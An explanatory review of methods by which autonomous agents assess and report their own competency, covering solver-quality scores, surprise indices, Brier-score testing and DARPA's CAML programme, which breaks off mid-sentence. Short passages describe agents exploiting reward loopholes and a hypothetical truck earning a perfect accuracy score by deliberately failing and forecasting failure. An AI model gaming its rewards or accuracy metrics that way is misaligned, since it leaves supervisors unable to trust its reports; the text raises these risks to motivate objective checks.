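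In their delivery experiments, Israelsen and colleagues used a surrogate made of two neural networks, one to predict the average reward and one to predict the spread. They trained it on 341 randomly generated road networks. On an unfamiliar map, the truck's planner is therefore compared with an estimate of what the trusted planner would have achieved. If the map is very different from the training maps, the estimate may be poor, and the dispatcher couldn't tell from the score. The 2019 paper recommends that the surrogate also predict its own uncertainty, which would show where its estimates are reliable.

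### From two sets of rewards to one score

The score begins with the Hellinger distance *H*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Israelsen and colleagues approximate each set of rewards by a bell curve. If the trusted planner's rewards have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of the truck's own planner have μ₂ and σ₂, then

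H² = 1 − √[2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)] × exp[−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))]

This distance needs two adjustments. It has no sign, so on its own it doesn't show which planner is better. It also takes no account of scale. Two planners that reliably earn 1 point and 2 points have almost no overlap, yet the difference is trivial if rewards on other tasks range from −1,000 to +1,000. The formula therefore includes a factor *f*, the gap between the two means divided by the range of rewards in the surrogate's training data:

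q = ± f^κ × H, positive if the truck's planner has the higher mean and negative if it has the lower

score = 2 / (1 + e^(−5q))

The score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means the two planners are equal. The 2025 paper by Israelsen and colleagues gives the difference in means the opposite sign and divides *q* by 5. This conflicts with the paper's table of worked cases, so the form given here uses the sign from the 2019 paper and multiplies *q* by 5, which fits the table.

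Suppose the trusted planner averages 100 points and the truck's planner averages 60, both with a standard deviation of 50. Rewards across the training tasks span 400 points, and the exponent κ is 0.5. Then:

- H² = 1 − e^(−0.08) = 0.077, so H = 0.277
- f = 40/400 = 0.1, and its square root is 0.316
- q = −0.316 × 0.277 = −0.088
- score = 2 / (1 + e^0.438) = 0.78

Israelsen and colleagues suggest reading the score loosely as a multiple of the trusted planner's competency. The multiple is only approximate, since the truck's planner scores 0.78 but earns 60 per cent of the trusted planner's average. The score also depends on the range of rewards in the training tasks. The same two planners would give a score of 0.93 if those rewards spanned 4,000 points, and 0.40 if they spanned 40. A company that trains its surrogate on a wider variety of maps will therefore see scores closer to 1, even if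 its trucks plan no better. In a worked case in the 2025 paper, a planner with a lower mean and a larger spread than the reference scores 0.667 when the rewards span 5 points and 0.002 when they span 0.05.

The formula also handles spread oddly. When the two means are equal, *f* is zero and the score is 1, however erratic one of the planners is. When the means differ but the two sets of rewards overlap heavily, extra spread in one set can push the score further above or below 1. If the sets barely overlap, extra spread can move the score back toward 1. Raising the standard deviation of the truck's planner from 50 to 200 lowers the example score from 0.78 to 0.58, which seems reasonable. But if that planner averaged 140 points instead of 60, the same increase would raise its score from 1.22 to 1.42. Few dispatchers would count unpredictability as an advantage, so a solver score above 1 should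 be reported with an outcome score.

The bell curve is also a weak point, because the truck's rewards fall into two clusters, arrivals and captures. Israelsen and colleagues concede that a mean and a standard deviation may not describe them well. A histogram version of the Hellinger distance would keep the two clusters separate, but the surrogate would then have to predict a whole histogram for each new map. The only justification for the exponent of 0.5 is that it gave sensible results, and the 2019 paper suggests using studies with people to find a better value.

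### How far ahead the truck has to search

Tree search is convenient for testing the score because changing one setting can make the planner better or worse. Israelsen and colleagues varied the search depth, the number of steps the planner looks ahead, on two road networks. In both, the truck reached the junction it was heading for with probability 0.7 and otherwise ended up at a different neighbouring one. It earned 2,000 points for arriving at its destination, lost 2,000 if captured, and lost 200 for each step on the road.

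The small network had 13 junctions and a reference search depth of 9. Searches of depth 6 to 10 scored about the same as the reference, while depths 1 to 3 did much worse. The large network had 45 junctions and a reference depth of 25. Israelsen and colleagues tried every third depth from 1 to 28, and only depths 22 and 28 came close to the reference. Depths 7 and 10 did very badly, although they had scored about the same as the reference on the small network.

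A company that had tuned its planner on a small town could easily miss this, because the same software would still produce a route. With the solver score, the company would see the problem before the truck left. The two experiments also differed in the discount factor and in the number of simulations per decision, 100 on the small network and 1,000 on the large one. The extra simulations should have helped the shallow searches, so they don't explain the poor results.

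The search of depth 1 scored 0.83 on the large network, which is surprisingly good. Israelsen and colleagues think that searches of depth 4 to 19 look far enough ahead to make the truck hesitate, and it loses points for every step of delay, while a search of depth 1 doesn't look far enough ahead to cause this. If so, searching a little deeper can lower the score. An engineer can't assume that a planner improves steadily with more computing time.

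In these experiments, Israelsen and colleagues simulated both planners directly. They used the surrogate to test how the scores changed with how reliably the truck followed its steering, using the small network and a reference of depth 8. When the truck went in its intended direction a quarter of the time, a search of depth 3 did slightly better than the reference, and a search of depth 1 did moderately worse. When it did so three-quarters of the time, depth 3 did slightly worse than the reference and depth 1 did much worse. Looking far ahead probably helps less when the truck seldom goes where it is steered.

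Designers can also use the surrogate before deployment. Its predictions showed that the reference planner's rewards became volatile when the truck's steering was less than 90 per cent reliable. Below about 65 per cent, changing how readily the search tries new actions might do little to help. A designer who expects such conditions would do better to change other settings or use a different type of planner.

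Every planner in these tests was a version of the same tree search. The score should also work for planners of different types, since it needs only their rewards, but the experiments don't test this.

### Checking the model against events

Both planners in the comparison assume that the model is right. Statisticians would treat the model's validity as a question of goodness of fit, meaning how likely the model would be to produce the recorded events. The truck logs the state, action and reward at each step. If the software and the model define these the same way, only the transition probabilities remain to be tested.

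Suppose the model gives the gang a 70 per cent chance of turning left at a junction, but the gang turned left on only 50 of 100 recorded visits. If the model were correct, a count that far from 70 would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 such records, so either the model is wrong about the junction or something has changed there.

A log of the truck's poor decisions tests the model of the gang's habits as well as a log of excellent ones, though it covers only the situations that the truck got into. Established tests exist for models with explicit transition probabilities and fully visible states, and related measures cover some models with hidden states. But when the probabilities exist only inside a simulator or a neural network, Israelsen and colleagues regard measuring goodness of fit as an open problem.

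For a first delivery in a new town, where there is no log, they suggest checking other properties of the model. A formal check could establish in advance that, in the model, the truck can reach its goal or escape from certain positions with some minimum probability. That would show the model is usable for planning, but not that it is accurate.

The surprise index is a quicker check, which an agent can make after a single observation. The agent has a predicted probability for each thing it might observe. When the observation *e* arrives, the agent adds up the probabilities of everything it considered less likely:

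SI(e) = the sum of p(i) over all possible observations i with p(i) < p(e)

An index near 0 means the outcome was very surprising. For example, a robot predicts a 60 per cent chance of seeing no craters, 25 per cent of seeing one, 12 per cent of seeing two and 3 per cent of seeing three. If it sees two, the index is 0.03, because only three craters would have been less likely. If it sees one, the index is 0.15.

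The definition suits continuous quantities such as position, where the most expected value gives an index of 1, but it can fail for counts. If the robot is 97 per cent sure that it will see no craters, and sees none, the formula gives 0.03 and the robot treats the expected result as a surprise. Including the probability of the observed event, as a p-value does, solves this.

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) turns the index into a measure of model quality. A designer lists the quantities that matter for the task, such as the robot's coordinates. At each step, the agent computes the index for every quantity and takes the lowest value. The calculation is fast enough to run throughout a task. Because the agent checks each quantity separately, it can miss an impossible combination of plausible values. For example, a robot's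 east-west and north-south positions might each look normal but together put it on the wrong side of a wall.

### Tracking the designers' assumptions

A low surprise index shows that something is wrong with the model, but not why. Gautam, Cao, Goodrich and Crandall developed assumption-alignment tracking to help find the cause. As Israelsen and colleagues describe it, the method uses yes-or-no checks, each of which tests during operation whether an assumption essential to the task still holds. A failed check shows engineers which assumption to investigate. For the delivery truck, the assumptions might include that the ground sensors can locate the gang, that the truck fits on every road and that its processor has not overheated.

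The main objection remains that a complex agent has too many assumptions to list. Israelsen and colleagues add that nobody can know in advance which ones will matter. They also say that an agent may find a loophole in its rewards and behave in a way its designers did not want, without breaking any assumption.

Assumption checks seem worth including even when the list of assumptions is incomplete, though the gaps are a reason not to rely on these checks alone. Checking the few assumptions most likely to fail could catch common faults with little effort. Simulated forecasts have similar gaps, and Israelsen and colleagues themselves call explicit assumptions a powerful starting point and offer their own indicators as a complement.

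Conlon and colleagues raise a different objection, which the reply does not address. They point out that such monitoring gives a valuable picture of the agent's present condition but does not predict whether the task will fail. They make the same criticism of "robot vitals", a method by Ramesh and colleagues that monitors a robot's health during a task. A dispatcher who learns that one ground sensor has failed still needs a new forecast to decide whether to stop the truck.

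### Reassessing in the middle of a task

In the event-triggered method of Conlon and colleagues, the agent simulates the task many times before starting, stores the predicted states for each step, and computes and reports an outcome score. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction for that step. Whenever the lowest surprise index is at or below a set threshold, the agent simulates the rest of the task from its current position, replaces the stored predictions, and reports a new score.

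In their 2023 simulation of cargo deliveries among craters and dust zones, Conlon and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05. The agent monitored the number of craters and dust zones within ten grid squares, so it could react before it reached them. It had learned its routes on an empty grid, so it could not learn to cope with obstacles by itself. When the obstacles moved without warning, the way the agent assessed itself strongly affected deliveries (F(2, 297) = 44.1), and the advantage of rechecking over a single assessment at the start was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). These statistics make chance an unlikely explanation for the advantage of rechecking, but they don't measure how many extra deliveries it produced.

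Another experiment tested whether the score followed changes in difficulty as the agent headed for a single goal. In one condition, obstacles appeared at step 10 and vanished at step 30. In the other, they were present from the start, vanished at step 10 and returned at step 30. Over 100 episodes of each, the agent's confidence differed significantly between the conditions at the start, after the first change and after the second. The *t* statistics, which express a difference relative to its uncertainty, were 110.0, 27.7 and 37.5.

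The score therefore responded to improvements as well as setbacks. The surprise index can't distinguish between them, because an unexpectedly clear road is as surprising as an unexpectedly blocked one. Only the new simulation shows whether the task has become easier or harder. The 2024 paper gives a practical reason to care about both. A supervisor who knows how the robot is doing can take manual control if it is struggling, or leave it alone and attend to something else if it is doing better than planned.

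The threshold determines how often the agent reassesses itself. Even with a perfect model, a continuous quantity's index falls below 0.05 by chance on one step in 20, so a threshold of 0.05 triggers some unnecessary reassessments. With two independent quantities, this happens on about one step in ten, or roughly five times in 50 steps. These false alarms waste computing time but do little other harm, since the new forecast should be close to the old one. Missed alarms are worse, because the supervisor keeps relying on an outdated score. Conlon and colleagues tested the 2024 version in simulation and on a real robot. They found that the model-quality measure responded to unexpected observations, and they examined how different thresholds affected the method's accuracy and how much computation it needed.

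A new forecast is useful only if the model accounts for the surprise. This was easy in the 2023 test because the model already had the right rules of movement and needed only the positions of the obstacles. If dust had made the real agent drift more than the model allowed, the alarm could have gone off repeatedly, and each new forecast would have contained the same mistake.

### A drone that learns its own model

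Agents that learn their model from data make this problem harder. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* applies outcome assessment to a small uncrewed aircraft on simulated reconnaissance missions. Soldiers need only ten days of training to operate the Raven, one such aircraft, so an operator may not know how it behaves in bad weather. The group's earlier work covered only limited missions with a single target. The 2025 missions had several targets and varied weather, with randomly changing wind.

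The aircraft's model of the world is a recurrent neural network, which can keep track of events over time. Given the current state and an action, it predicts the probabilities of possible next states. The researchers trained it on flights with random actions so that the data would cover a wide variety of situations. To plan, the aircraft draws random sequences of actions, uses the network to predict where each would lead, and ranks them with a handwritten reward function. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the new observation. The researchers chose this simple planner because it needs little design work, and they accepted that it would probably add uncertainty.

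The computation needed for an outcome assessment is a serious concern for such an aircraft. It grows with the number and length of the simulated runs, and it grows quickly if the aircraft also has to plan at every simulated step. For example, if the aircraft simulates 100 missions of 200 steps each and considers 500 candidate sequences of 20 actions at every step, the network has to make 200 million predictions for one assessment. An aircraft with little room for a processor or battery could not repeat this often. It could reduce the computation by waiting for a surprise before it reassesses itself. It could also reuse simulated trajectories from earlier assessments, a method McGinley has explored.

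The drone study analysed how well its outcome reports performed and how much computation they required. The scores followed changes in what the aircraft could achieve. The study describes solver quality and model validity as measurable for agents that plan with a Markov decision process, but it develops only the outcome score. The researchers set the weather themselves, so they knew what had changed between missions, but an operator in the field who saw a low score could not tell whether the wind, the random planner or the learned model had caused it.

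A learned model also risks making the forecast too optimistic, because the aircraft uses the same network to choose its plan and to forecast the result. The planner picks the sequence that the network rates best, which favours sequences whose results the network overestimates. The outcome forecast then repeats the overestimate. Correcting this requires a comparison with real flights, since running more simulated missions will not help.

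### Combining the scores

The table compares the two simplest reports, one that gives every indicator and one that gives only the lowest. The scores are invented and cover three cases of the delivery problem.

| Case | Outcome (−1 to +1) | Solver quality (0 to 2) | Model validity (0 to 1) | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gang blocks the only road | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | Cancel, or change the starting point |
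| The planner has not finished | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.60 | Let it finish |
| The gang is faster than in the model | +0.7 | 1.0 | 0.01 | Don't rely on the forecast |

A dispatcher who sees all three numbers can tell the cases apart if she understands what each one means. Reporting only the lowest number is simpler, but it fails here because the scales differ. The lowest number in the last row is 0.01, which looks neutral on the outcome scale but is a severe warning about the model. Even if a designer first rescales every score to run from −1 to +1, the lowest scores become −1, −1 and −0.98, so the dispatcher would get nearly the same report in three cases that need different responses.

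Rescaling also gives a perfect planner a score of 0, because a planner that exactly matches an optimal reference scores 1, the middle of the solver scale. The lowest score could then never be positive, even with an accurate model on an easy map. To avoid this, a designer would have to treat any solver score of 1 or more as fully satisfactory.

Naming the worst factor along with its score doesn't solve the problem either. In the second row, the outcome score is still the lowest after rescaling, at −1 compared with −0.9 for the planner, so the report would name the outcome instead of the cause.

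A better rule would follow the dependence between the factors by having the agent check the model first. If the model fits badly, the agent would warn the dispatcher that the forecast is unreliable. If the model is sound, the agent would check the planner, and it would present the outcome score as a verdict on the job only if the planner is also good enough. This rule gives the right response in all three rows. Israelsen and colleagues mention that a worst-case score could account for the one-way dependence, but they do not work out how.

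Designers would still have to decide what counts as good enough for each factor. Limits that are too strict would often give the dispatcher a warning in place of a forecast she could have used, while limits that are too loose would give her confident forecasts from a bad model. The rule can be shorter for some agents. An agent that computes the best policy exactly doesn't need a solver score, and one that estimates unknown transition probabilities as it goes could merge the checks on its planner and its model. Whether supervisors prefer one score or several depends on what they have to decide.

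## Testing whether a self-assessment is accurate

However designers combine the scores, they are useful to a supervisor only if they match the agent's later results. A self-assessment can be accurate even when the agent is bad at its task. If the gang catches a truck on every run, and the truck's software always forecasts a zero chance of success, the self-assessment is perfect. Forecasts can also be good in one respect and poor in another. They are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 70 per cent of the runs with a forecast of 0.7 succeed. They discriminate if the runs that succeed have higher forecasts than the runs that fail.

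### Three forecasts for the same ten deliveries

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, reflects both calibration and discrimination. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, define it as the average squared error of the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fₙ − oₙ)²

Here N is the number of runs, fₙ is the forecast probability of success on run *n*, and oₙ is 1 if that run succeeded and 0 if it failed. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

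Suppose a truck makes ten deliveries and six succeed. If its software forecasts a 0.8 chance of success for every delivery, each success adds 0.04 and each failure adds 0.64, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64)/10 = 0.28. A constant forecast of 0.6 scores 0.24. Now suppose the software forecasts 0.9 for five deliveries, which all succeed, and 0.3 for the other five, of which one succeeds. The score is then (5 × 0.01 + 0.49 + 4 × 0.09)/10 = 0.09.

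The reasons for the differences become clear if we split the score into parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + miscalibration − separation

Outcome variance is the success rate times the failure rate, here 0.6 × 0.4, and it does not depend on the forecasts. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each forecast and the success rate of the runs that received it. Separation is the average squared gap between those success rates and the overall success rate.

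| Forecast | Outcome variance | Miscalibration | Separation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every run | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 for every run | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 for five runs, 0.3 for five | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The constant forecast of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the dispatcher decide which runs to cancel, because it is the same for every run. Suppose, as before, that an arrival earns 400 points and a capture loses 1,300. A run is then worth approving if its chance of success is above about 0.76. With the forecast of 0.6, she would cancel all ten runs, which avoids a loss but earns nothing. With the overconfident forecast of 0.8, she would approve all ten and lose 2,800 points. To find the profitable runs, she needs forecasts with discrimination, meaning that they separate likely successes from likely failures. With the third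 set of forecasts, which does this, she would approve the five runs rated 0.9 and earn 2,000 points.

Brier scores from different tasks are hard to compare, because outcome variance depends on how often the agent succeeds. On an easy map where 95 per cent of deliveries succeed, a constant forecast of 0.95 scores about 0.05. That is better than the 0.09 in the table, although the constant forecast can't distinguish one run from another. A fair baseline is a constant forecast equal to the success rate on the same task. An agent that scores above 0.25 does worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, which always scores 0.25.

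To measure discrimination alone, engineers can pair every successful run with every failed one. The AUC (area under the curve) is the fraction of pairs in which the successful run had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. The third set of forecasts has an AUC of 22/24, or 0.92, while any constant forecast has 0.5. A good AUC is no evidence of calibration. If the software lowered its 0.9 forecasts to 0.5 and raised its 0.3 forecasts to 0.4, the AUC would stay at 0.92, but the dispatcher would cancel every run.

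Engineers can put the share of simulated runs that met the standard, which the agent has already computed, into the Brier formula. They can't use an outcome score at order 1 because it isn't a probability. The Brier score tests the forecast of success, but not the forecast of how far results will land above or below the standard. To test that, engineers have to compare the whole distributions of forecast and actual results, such as delivery times.

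A real test also needs many more than ten deliveries. Even if a forecast of 0.9 is exactly right, the success rate over 100 such deliveries can easily be anywhere from 84 to 96 per cent.

### The four measures of a defence programme

Forecasts can be accurate on average but badly wrong in particular conditions. Suppose the truck's software forecasts a 0.9 probability of success for each of 1,000 deliveries. The truck succeeds on 94 per cent of the 900 deliveries it makes on dry roads and 54 per cent of the 100 it makes in snow. The overall success rate is 90 per cent, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated, but a dispatcher who relied on them in snow would see nearly half her deliveries fail.

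DARPA (2019), the US defence research agency, announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme because autonomous systems could not warn their human partners when changes in weather or lighting affected their competency. DARPA's *CAML*, a summary of the now completed programme, adds that learning systems could not report how complete their training was for a given task. DARPA asked its contractors to specify measures of how well a self-assessment works. Israelsen and colleagues list these measures as coverage, correctness, fidelity and reliability. They were for agents that did not use the assessments to improve their performance. This restriction makes accuracy easier to test, because an agent that changes its route after predicting a poor result no longer provides a result for the route it assessed.

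*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports results from the second year of the programme. Planer and Sierchio's employer, the defence company BAE Systems, built a competency monitor for a simulated self-driving car. The car used a neural network to estimate the distance to obstacles from camera images and had to manoeuvre if an obstacle was within 8 metres. The researchers generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

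The monitor then learned which conditions affected the network's performance. It used a statistical method that groups data by recurring themes, and the researchers gave it information about the network's errors to make the groups relevant to competency. From the conditions in a new image, the monitor predicted how well the network would perform and which "strategy" the network would use. A strategy is a group of similar activity patterns inside the network. If the network processes a dark image with a strategy it normally uses for sunny ones, the strategy is probably wrong.

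| Measure | Question | Result in Planer and Sierchio |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the assessment include every condition that influences competency? | Above 95% |
| Correctness | Does it get the effect of each condition right? | 90% when predicting one strategy, 100% when predicting the likely mix of strategies |
| Fidelity | Does it predict the level of competency accurately? | 80% for a summary over a few combinations of conditions, 99% with all the learned detail |
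| Reliability | Does the agent maintain the stated level? | No figure |

These percentages are less impressive than they look. A predicted mix of strategies is harder to get wrong than a single prediction, which may explain some of the rise from 90 to 100 per cent. Planer and Sierchio base fidelity on the Brier score, where 0 is best, but they do not explain how they convert it to a percentage. They also measured the network's competency on its training images, and networks usually do better on those than on new ones. They do not say whether the four measures used the other half of the images. Both halves came from the same simulator, so the results do not show how the monitor would handle weather that the simulator lacks.

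The fidelity figures suggest a practical trade-off. An operator can easily remember a summary such as "less accurate in the dark", but the monitor was more accurate when it could use all the conditions it had learned.

The missing reliability figure matters most to an operator, because reliability concerns whether the machine meets her requirement. In Planer and Sierchio's example, a car in sunshine must detect 99 per cent of obstacles in time to avoid them. The monitor would estimate the chance of a missed obstacle and suggest an alternative to the operator or the car. In the printed paper, it makes this suggestion when failure is more than 99 per cent likely, which is presumably a slip, because that would be far too late to meet the requirement.

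### Forecasting success with a learned model

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed tested forecasts from agents that learn their model of the world from data. In their first 2022 study, they trained a neural network on records of random actions. Given only the starting state, the network simulated complete attempts at a task, including the effects of chance. They tested it in simulation on CartPole, where a moving cart must keep a pole upright, and Pusher, where a two-jointed arm must push a ball to a target.

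Across 1,000 starting conditions per task, the network's Brier score was 0.145 for CartPole and 0.088 for Pusher. A simpler network, which had no memory and assumed each next state followed a bell curve, scored 0.218 and 0.199. Another network predicted only one future, so its forecasts were always 0 or 1 and its Brier score was the fraction it got wrong, 31 per cent for CartPole and 16 per cent for Pusher. Acharya and colleagues also plotted forecast probabilities against observed frequencies for Pusher. The full network came closest to perfect calibration but did not reach it, while the bell-curve network gave too many probabilities near 0 or 1.

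These forecasts allowed for chance in the world but not for gaps in the network's training. Better data can close such gaps but cannot remove the effect of a random gust of wind. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, tried to model the two separately. They trained several networks on the same data and used the disagreement among them as a sign of insufficient training. To avoid counting gaps in training as chance, they then trained another network on the differences between the actual attempts and the first networks' predictions.

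They tested the method on Pusher and on a simulated drone carrying a payload of unknown weight, with 250 scenarios for each result. The earlier method in the table is from the 2022 study.

| Task and training data | New method | Earlier method | Bell-curve network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher, ample data | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Pusher, one-tenth of the data | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
| Drone, ample data | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
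| Drone, limited data | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

The new method had the lowest score in every row. With limited data, however, the drone's score of 0.245 is barely better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get, so its forecasts would be of little use to an operator. The Pusher scores are much better, although without the arm's success rate one can't tell how much of that comes from discriminating between successes and failures.

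The earlier method's results show the risk of approving a method for one environment because it passed a test in a similar one. It scored 0.119 on a noisy version of Pusher in 2022, but a much worse 0.391 on a somewhat different noisy version in 2023.

### An agent that marks its own work

The main objection to self-assessment is that the agent judges itself with its own model, so an error in the model can make it confidently wrong. For example, if the gang is slower in the truck's model than in reality, the truck's simulations might give a 95 per cent chance of success when the real chance is 60 per cent. Over many deliveries, the Brier score of these predictions would be about 0.36.

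Israelsen and colleagues compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at something overestimate their ability. The psychologist David Dunning argues that this happens because people need knowledge of a subject to recognise how little they know about it. A truck whose model contains no ambushes is in a similar position because it cannot simulate one.

If designers optimise a truck against the standard, and the standard counts only punctual arrivals, they could end up with a truck that drives so roughly that it ruins the doughnuts. Its forecasts of punctual arrival might still be perfectly accurate, so no test of accuracy would reveal the fault. Rewarding an agent for accuracy can also go wrong, because a truck could earn a perfect Brier score by driving straight to the gang every time and forecasting failure.

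Israelsen and colleagues point to two protections within their framework. Someone outside the agent sets the standard, so the agent can't make itself look better by lowering it. Each factor also serves as a check on the others. For example, a low surprise index during a run is a reason to doubt the model, and therefore to doubt a high outcome score. But a fixed standard does not correct a bad forecast, and the data behind the factors still come largely from the agent's own version of the task. Israelsen and colleagues therefore conclude that engineers also need objective measures, such as Brier scores against actual results.

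That is the strongest of the replies, because the gang's real speed affects deliveries whatever the model contains. It is harder to apply once supervisors act on the forecasts. If the dispatcher cancels every run with a forecast of 0.3, nobody finds out how many of those runs would have succeeded. The company would have to send some of the trucks anyway, perhaps with cheap cargo, or use records from before the dispatcher started seeing the forecasts.

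Past results are also weak evidence about conditions the agent has never encountered. *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) shows that a forecast can remain high in such conditions. The Pusher arm's forecast of success was 99.6 per cent in the ordinary task, 75.2 per cent with added random noise, and 84.3 per cent in states outside the range of the training data. Uncertainty due to gaps in training was highest for the out-of-range states, at 0.690 bits, compared with 0.508 for the noisy task and 0.376 for the ordinary one.

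The method therefore detected that the situation was unfamiliar, but a supervisor who saw only the chance of success would have preferred the unfamiliar task to the noisy one. The study does not compare the 84.3 per cent with actual attempts, so she might have been right. *Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024) trains the world model to predict the agent's competence as well as events. The model also has to learn this prediction from experience, so the prediction needs the same testing in unfamiliar conditions.

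Engineers can extend the record by deliberately testing in unusual conditions, but only in those they think of. A company could test its trucks in snow, fog and floods and still have no evidence about what happens when a gang starts using drones. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that designers find it difficult to anticipate how new conditions will arise in a system's surroundings. Collecting the data safely may also require special test ranges or detailed simulations.

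### Confidence scores from people who have watched the system

People who have watched a system succeed and fail could supply the confidence score themselves. They don't share the system's model, so they might notice errors that it can't detect. Researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tried this with software that decides whether a disturbance on the electricity grid came from a generator shutting down or from something else. The software is right about 85 per cent of the time.

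*Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores* (Fallon, Yin and Anderson, 2022) describes a pilot with one power systems expert. The expert first studied 62 past events, with labels showing which ones the software had misclassified, next to similar events that it had classified correctly. He sorted them into groups and looked for features that went with errors. He then spent three hours estimating the chance that the software would correctly classify each of 62 unlabelled events.

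He started with estimates of about 90 per cent for generator shutdowns and 70 per cent for other events, roughly the software's success rates in the first set. He then adjusted each estimate for features of the event. For instance, the software had been right on only 7 of 12 events with a certain kind of distortion, so he gave a similar event 60 per cent.

His scores did not significantly predict when the software would be right (p = 0.29), and the estimate linked higher confidence to more errors. The software's own confidence score was a significant predictor (p = 0.002), and the average of the two did somewhat better (p < 0.001). A novice's scores also did not significantly predict the software's performance (p = 0.55), and averaging them with the software's score did not improve prediction. Fallon and colleagues conclude that neither person learned from the learning stage where the software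 tends to fail.

The gain from averaging is interesting but uncertain, because it comes from one expert and 62 events, 14 of which the software had misclassified. The researchers also judged the scores by comparing p-values, which is a poor way to decide which of two predictors is better. Many of the events were chosen to resemble the software's errors, so the results might differ on an ordinary day's events.

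The analysis by Fallon and colleagues tests discrimination, not calibration. In their fitted equation, a software score of 0.4 corresponded to about a 69 per cent chance of a correct classification, and a score of 0.5 to about 94 per cent. The score helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but an operator who read it as a probability would have been much too pessimistic.

PNNL's news release *Want Better AI?* (2023) is more positive than the 2022 report. It states that humans predicted the system's performance more accurately than the system did, and that in some analyses the confidence score was twice as accurate when a human provided it. The release describes the same number of events and the same 85 per cent reliability as the report, but the report contains no such doubling, and its expert, working alone, did worse than the software. The release refers to a 2023 conference presentation,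 so the stronger claims may come from later analyses. The 2022 results support the narrower claim that an expert's judgement may add something to the software's own score.

Fallon and colleagues planned to recruit more experts and test them repeatedly, with feedback, until they could predict the software's decisions well enough. An expert can't score every event on a working grid, so PNNL intends to extend the scores to new events based on their similarity to events an expert has already rated. However, a disturbance unlike any in the rated set would have no close match to take a score from.

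## What a competency report should say

An agent could report far more about a delivery than a dispatcher has time to take in, so designers have to decide which facts to include before they choose the wording or layout.

### Four reports on one delivery

Suppose the doughnut truck is due to leave at dusk and the weather service forecasts fog. The software has made 400 deliveries in daylight, 12 in the dark and none in fog. In simulation the truck usually arrives before its deadline, so the outcome score is +0.4, and the planner matches its trusted reference with a score of 1.0. But over the past hour the ground sensors have recorded gang movements that are very unlikely under the model, so model validity is only 0.02. The software could report on this run in four ways.

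| Content | Report on tonight's run | Decision it supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | "Confidence: low" | Approve or cancel, or rank many trucks quickly | The cause of the low score, and whether anything would raise it |
| Separate scores | Outcome +0.4, planner 1.0, model 0.02 | Whether to rely on the forecast, let the planner finish or change the job | Which events the model gets wrong |
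| Conditions | "Reliable in daylight, little tested in the dark, untested in fog" | When and where to send the truck, and when to watch it closely | The odds on this particular map |
| Examples | Clips of the truck escaping at a crossroads and getting caught in a dead end | Where to expect trouble, and what to retrain | How often each kind of event happens |

An overall score suits a dispatcher who has many trucks to approve and no power to change their jobs, but it may not show her whether the odds are even or unknown. *Dave…I can assure you …that it's going to be all right …* describes an early proposal by Aitken to report self-confidence as one value from −1 to +1, with 0 for total uncertainty. On the outcome scale, by contrast, 0 means the expected gains and losses balance, and the agent may know this precisely. A dispatcher might accept a well-understood gamble with cheap cargo, but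 if the agent knows almost nothing about the job, she would do better to find out more first.

The separate scores give her reason not to rely on the favourable forecast, but they don't show what the gang is doing differently. If the report stated which prediction failed, she might know the reason, such as a police roadblock.

A statement of conditions, such as "reliable in daylight", lets her use knowledge the agent lacks, such as the weather forecast for the whole route. Acharya and colleagues argue that an agent that can indicate both whether it can do the task and what affects its performance will help users trust it appropriately. But "reliable in daylight" summarizes past runs, so it includes nothing about today's map. It also needs a stated standard for "reliable".

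For tonight's run, the most useful short report would probably combine the outcome forecast with the fact that most undermines it: the truck would normally arrive on time, but the gang is not behaving as the model predicts.

### DARPA's programme and its statements

DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) illustrates the aim of the Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme with a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it distinguishes people from objects with 90 per cent accuracy in such conditions and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99 per cent accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts.

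The rider needs both figures, but the car with the longer record is not necessarily the better choice. If the other car was right on 98 of 99 attempts, its long-run accuracy is probably above 94 per cent, which is better than 90. Its short record matters more for rare dangers, such as a pedestrian lying in the road, which may never have come up in 99 attempts.

According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, DARPA planned three years of research followed by a year of demonstrations on military platforms. The research had three parts: a memory of the conditions a system had encountered, a summary of the strategies it used, and a learning method that turned both into statements people could understand.

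BAE Systems called its competency monitor MindfuL. Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* describes how it worked in 2020. The themes it learns from past data are "topics" such as "dark", "rain" or "shiny". In use, it compares the current surroundings with past ones by computing the relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another. If past scenes were 80 per cent "clear" and 20 per cent "dark", and the current one is 10 per cent "clear" and 90 per cent "dark", the relative entropy is

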